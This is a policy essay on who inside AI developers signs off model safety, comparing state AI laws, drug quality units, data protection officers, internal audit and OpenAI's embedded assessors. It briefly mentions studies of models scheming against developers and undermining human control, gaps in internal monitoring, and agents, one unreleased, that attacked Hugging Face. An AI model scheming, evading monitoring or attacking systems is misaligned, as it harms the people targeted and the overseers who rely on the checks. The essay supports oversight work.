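California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using very large amounts of computing power. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, how it uses those assessments when deciding on a release, and what internal governance it has to make sure staff follow the process. It must comply with that framework or risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

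No clause requires companies to separate safety sign-off from delivery. A company could put its safety staff under the head of sales and still comply with the law, as long as it described the arrangement accurately. Because developers must keep the promises they publish, the law may discourage them from making ambitious ones. A developer that promises its head of safety a veto can break the law by overruling her, but it could legally overrule her if it had promised only a right to comment.

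SB 53 does more to support the appeal route. It protects employees who assess or manage critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and brief officers and directors on the reports at least once a quarter. An evaluator at the imaginary company could use this channel to bypass the head of research, but it would be slow for a launch due on Tuesday, and the leaky biology filter might not count as a specific and substantial danger.

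New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). The version the legislature first passed, in June 2025, would also have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the bill closer to California's law. Even the stricter version did not regulate which executive decides whether to release a model.

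Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026, and it also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The audits add an outside check but don't change who reports to whom within the company.

An annual auditor cannot delay a launch that happens between visits. OpenAI released four GPT-6 models between early September and mid-November 2026, so an auditor who came once a year would read about most decisions months later. The auditor could still notice a pattern that no single launch reveals, such as safety staff whose objections always end in a compromise. But an auditor who only checks whether a company follows its own framework will pass any reporting line the framework describes, including one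 where the same executive ships the system and signs off its safety.

### Drug batches and data protection officers

American drug makers must give reviewers far more power. Section 211.22 of the federal drug regulations requires each manufacturer to have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging, labels and finished drugs. The unit also approves procedures and specifications that affect a drug's quality, and checks production records to make sure staff have fully investigated any errors. A drug made in breach of the manufacturing rules is legally "adulterated", even if nothing is wrong with the drug itself.

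The law therefore gives the unit stop authority. An equivalent rule at the imaginary company would let the head of safety reject the model, and the head of research could not then legally ship it.

Yet the regulation does not specify whom the unit's head must report to. In its non-binding 2006 guidance on quality systems, the Food and Drug Administration says it normally expects manufacturing and quality units to remain independent of each other. It accepts one person doing both jobs in "very limited circumstances", and recommends that in those cases another qualified person who is not involved in production periodically review the quality work. By contrast, the US bank guidelines on risk chiefs barred a business head from overseeing risk management.

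An AI company would find the drug rule harder to apply. A laboratory can measure whether a batch of tablets meets its specification, but there is no agreed specification for a safe AI model. A head of safety with the same veto would therefore have to rely on judgement more often than on measurement, and a chief executive would have more grounds to question her decisions.

European data protection law requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who reports directly to the highest level of management. The employer may not tell the officer how to do the job or dismiss the officer for doing it. The officer may hold another post only if it creates no conflict of interest, a test that does not depend on the organisation chart.

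In February 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on when a data protection officer's other duties create a conflict of interest. X-FAB Dresden, a German chip maker, had removed a data protection officer who also chaired its works council, the body that represents employees. The court held that a conflict may exist if the other post involves deciding why and how personal data is processed, because the officer would then be checking their own decisions. It left the German courts to decide whether there was a conflict in this case. That June, Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled for the company, finding that the chair of a works council typically cannot also serve as data protection officer.

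The ruling does not apply to AI safety officers. But Anthropic's arrangement would fail a similar test if Sam McCandlish still leads pretraining, because he would be deciding how to build the models whose risks he signs off. Glaese's role would fail it too. Giving either of them a different boss would not help, because the conflict comes from the tasks they do.

The case also shows a drawback of strict conflict rules. X-FAB used the rule to remove an officer whom German law otherwise protected from dismissal without good cause. A chief executive who wanted to remove a stubborn head of safety could give her a minor role in development and later cite that role as a conflict of interest.

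### Schuett's third line

After proposing a chief risk officer, Jonas Schuett argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* for a different kind of independence, with less power to block a release and better access to the board. The internal auditors, who form the third line, would typically report through the board's audit committee. They would look for risk practices that do not work, give directors a more accurate picture of the company's risks, and receive reports from whistleblowers.

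The imaginary company's auditors might discover that the head of research had shortened the head of safety's last four reports before the chief executive saw them. A board that meets a few times a year is unlikely to learn this by asking the executives involved.

Schuett warned that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that its value depends on whether the auditors can recognise a bad practice. The last problem may be the hardest at an AI company. The people who best understand tests for deception have often just built one, and the IIA's rules would keep them from auditing their own recent work. Schuett called internal audit an obvious first step but accepted that it might not be enough.

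There is more evidence of the idea entering rules than of companies adopting it. The European code's assurance role follows the same logic, although the code calls for an internal audit function to take part only "if available". OpenAI's governance framework lists the officers who may propose changes to it, including a chief compliance officer and a chief information security officer, but it does not mention a chief risk officer or a head of internal audit. OpenAI promises to assess the framework at least once a year, but the assessment is based on factors that its own legal department considers, so it is not independent of management in Schuett's sense.

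Stock exchange rules could require AI companies to have internal auditors before AI law does. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function that assesses their risk management for the audit committee, and in autumn 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares. If either listed there, it would need such a function. The auditors would probably start with the accounts, and the exchange would not require them to examine safety tests.

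### Assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI has supported outside testing of early versions of its models since GPT-4, but has kept considerable control over what the testers could publish. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a standard confidentiality agreement. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post on the results, although communications staff are not an obvious choice to judge which findings are too sensitive to publish.

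Outside testers also found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring that year, so there were real faults to find.

After the Hugging Face incident, Sam Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. The same month, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended that such assessments be continuous, with detailed reports at least once a quarter and a clear way to escalate problems. OpenAI published its own principles for assessors, which included time for the company to fix a fault before anyone published it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

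OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers; Transluce, a non-profit research lab; and Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside a model as it works.

Apollo, METR and Goodfire have different tasks at OpenAI. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to investigate whether training encourages models to undermine human control and whether OpenAI would notice, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and will set its own priorities within agreed limits, according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers,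 and Mowshowitz thought its role looked much like contract work.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the conditions. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks from early December examining OpenAI's alignment tests. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI's staff use, and read the models' raw chains of thought. OpenAI will decide whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

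Critics found these terms narrow compared with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

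The limit on conversations matters because of the July merger. An evaluator who thinks a research executive has softened her findings cannot quietly tell an assessor who works down the corridor. Apollo also can't publish information from talks with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. This rule protects the company from rumour, but it works least well for exposing the gradual pressure that reporting lines can create, which is seldom documented.

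Transluce takes a disagreement about access or redactions first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). It may also raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings. This could be the most valuable term in the agreement because it gives directors an account of OpenAI's tests that no research executive has edited. But the procedure covers only disagreements about the assessment itself, and Transluce has no right to hold up a release.

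Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers computing costs and lends them devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and may screen them for security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. The company's protocols for the pilot also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, a common safeguard against assessors who hope to work for the company they are assessing. Goodfire has faced a larger conflict. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down.

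Assessors have more freedom to publish than METR had in June. Transluce has editorial control of its report, though OpenAI sees it first and can ask Transluce to remove confidential information. Apollo's terms do not allow OpenAI to request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Both assessors may explain how redactions affected their conclusions, as METR could at Anthropic. But Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face included an unreleased model, so under these terms the public might not learn what an assessor found about a similar model.

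### Who chooses and pays the auditor

OpenAI chose all four assessors and can decide not to invite them back. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a randomised trial in India that measured how much that kind of dependence can distort an outsider's report.

The state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on 473 plants and randomly assigned about half of them to a new system, in which the researchers allocated auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians also revisited some plants to repeat the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate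 reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. Independent measurements put the figure at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were choosing a convenient number rather than measuring badly.

Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system wrongly reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%, which would leave roughly 6% of readings. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants that had not hired them. Plants under the new system cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions.

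The trial is stronger evidence than anything from banks or aircraft about how checkers are affected by depending on the organisation they check, because it assigned plants to the new system at random. But Duflo and colleagues changed who chose the auditor, who paid and how results were checked all at once, so the trial does not isolate the effect of who chooses and pays. The repeat measurements may account for a large part of the improvement. The trial also concerned outside auditors, not employees. An employee who reports to the executive she checks probably depends on that person more than a Gujarat auditor did on any one client, but a good employer may also give her reasons to be honest that a plant owner never gave an auditor.

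OpenAI's pilot has changed some of these conditions, since Transluce takes no fee. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewers for a full outside review. But an unpaid assessor may still value access that the company can withdraw, especially if its reputation rests on having seen what others cannot. Auditors under the Illinois law will still depend on the developers they audit if those developers can pick, pay and replace them each year.

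Repeat measurements may be the easiest part of the trial to copy. A regulator could give a second assessor the same version of a model and a random selection of the first assessor's tests, then compare the results. This would work well for checking how often a filter fails, but less well for checking a judgement that a model is unlikely to deceive its developers, because two honest assessors could disagree and no measurement could show which was right.
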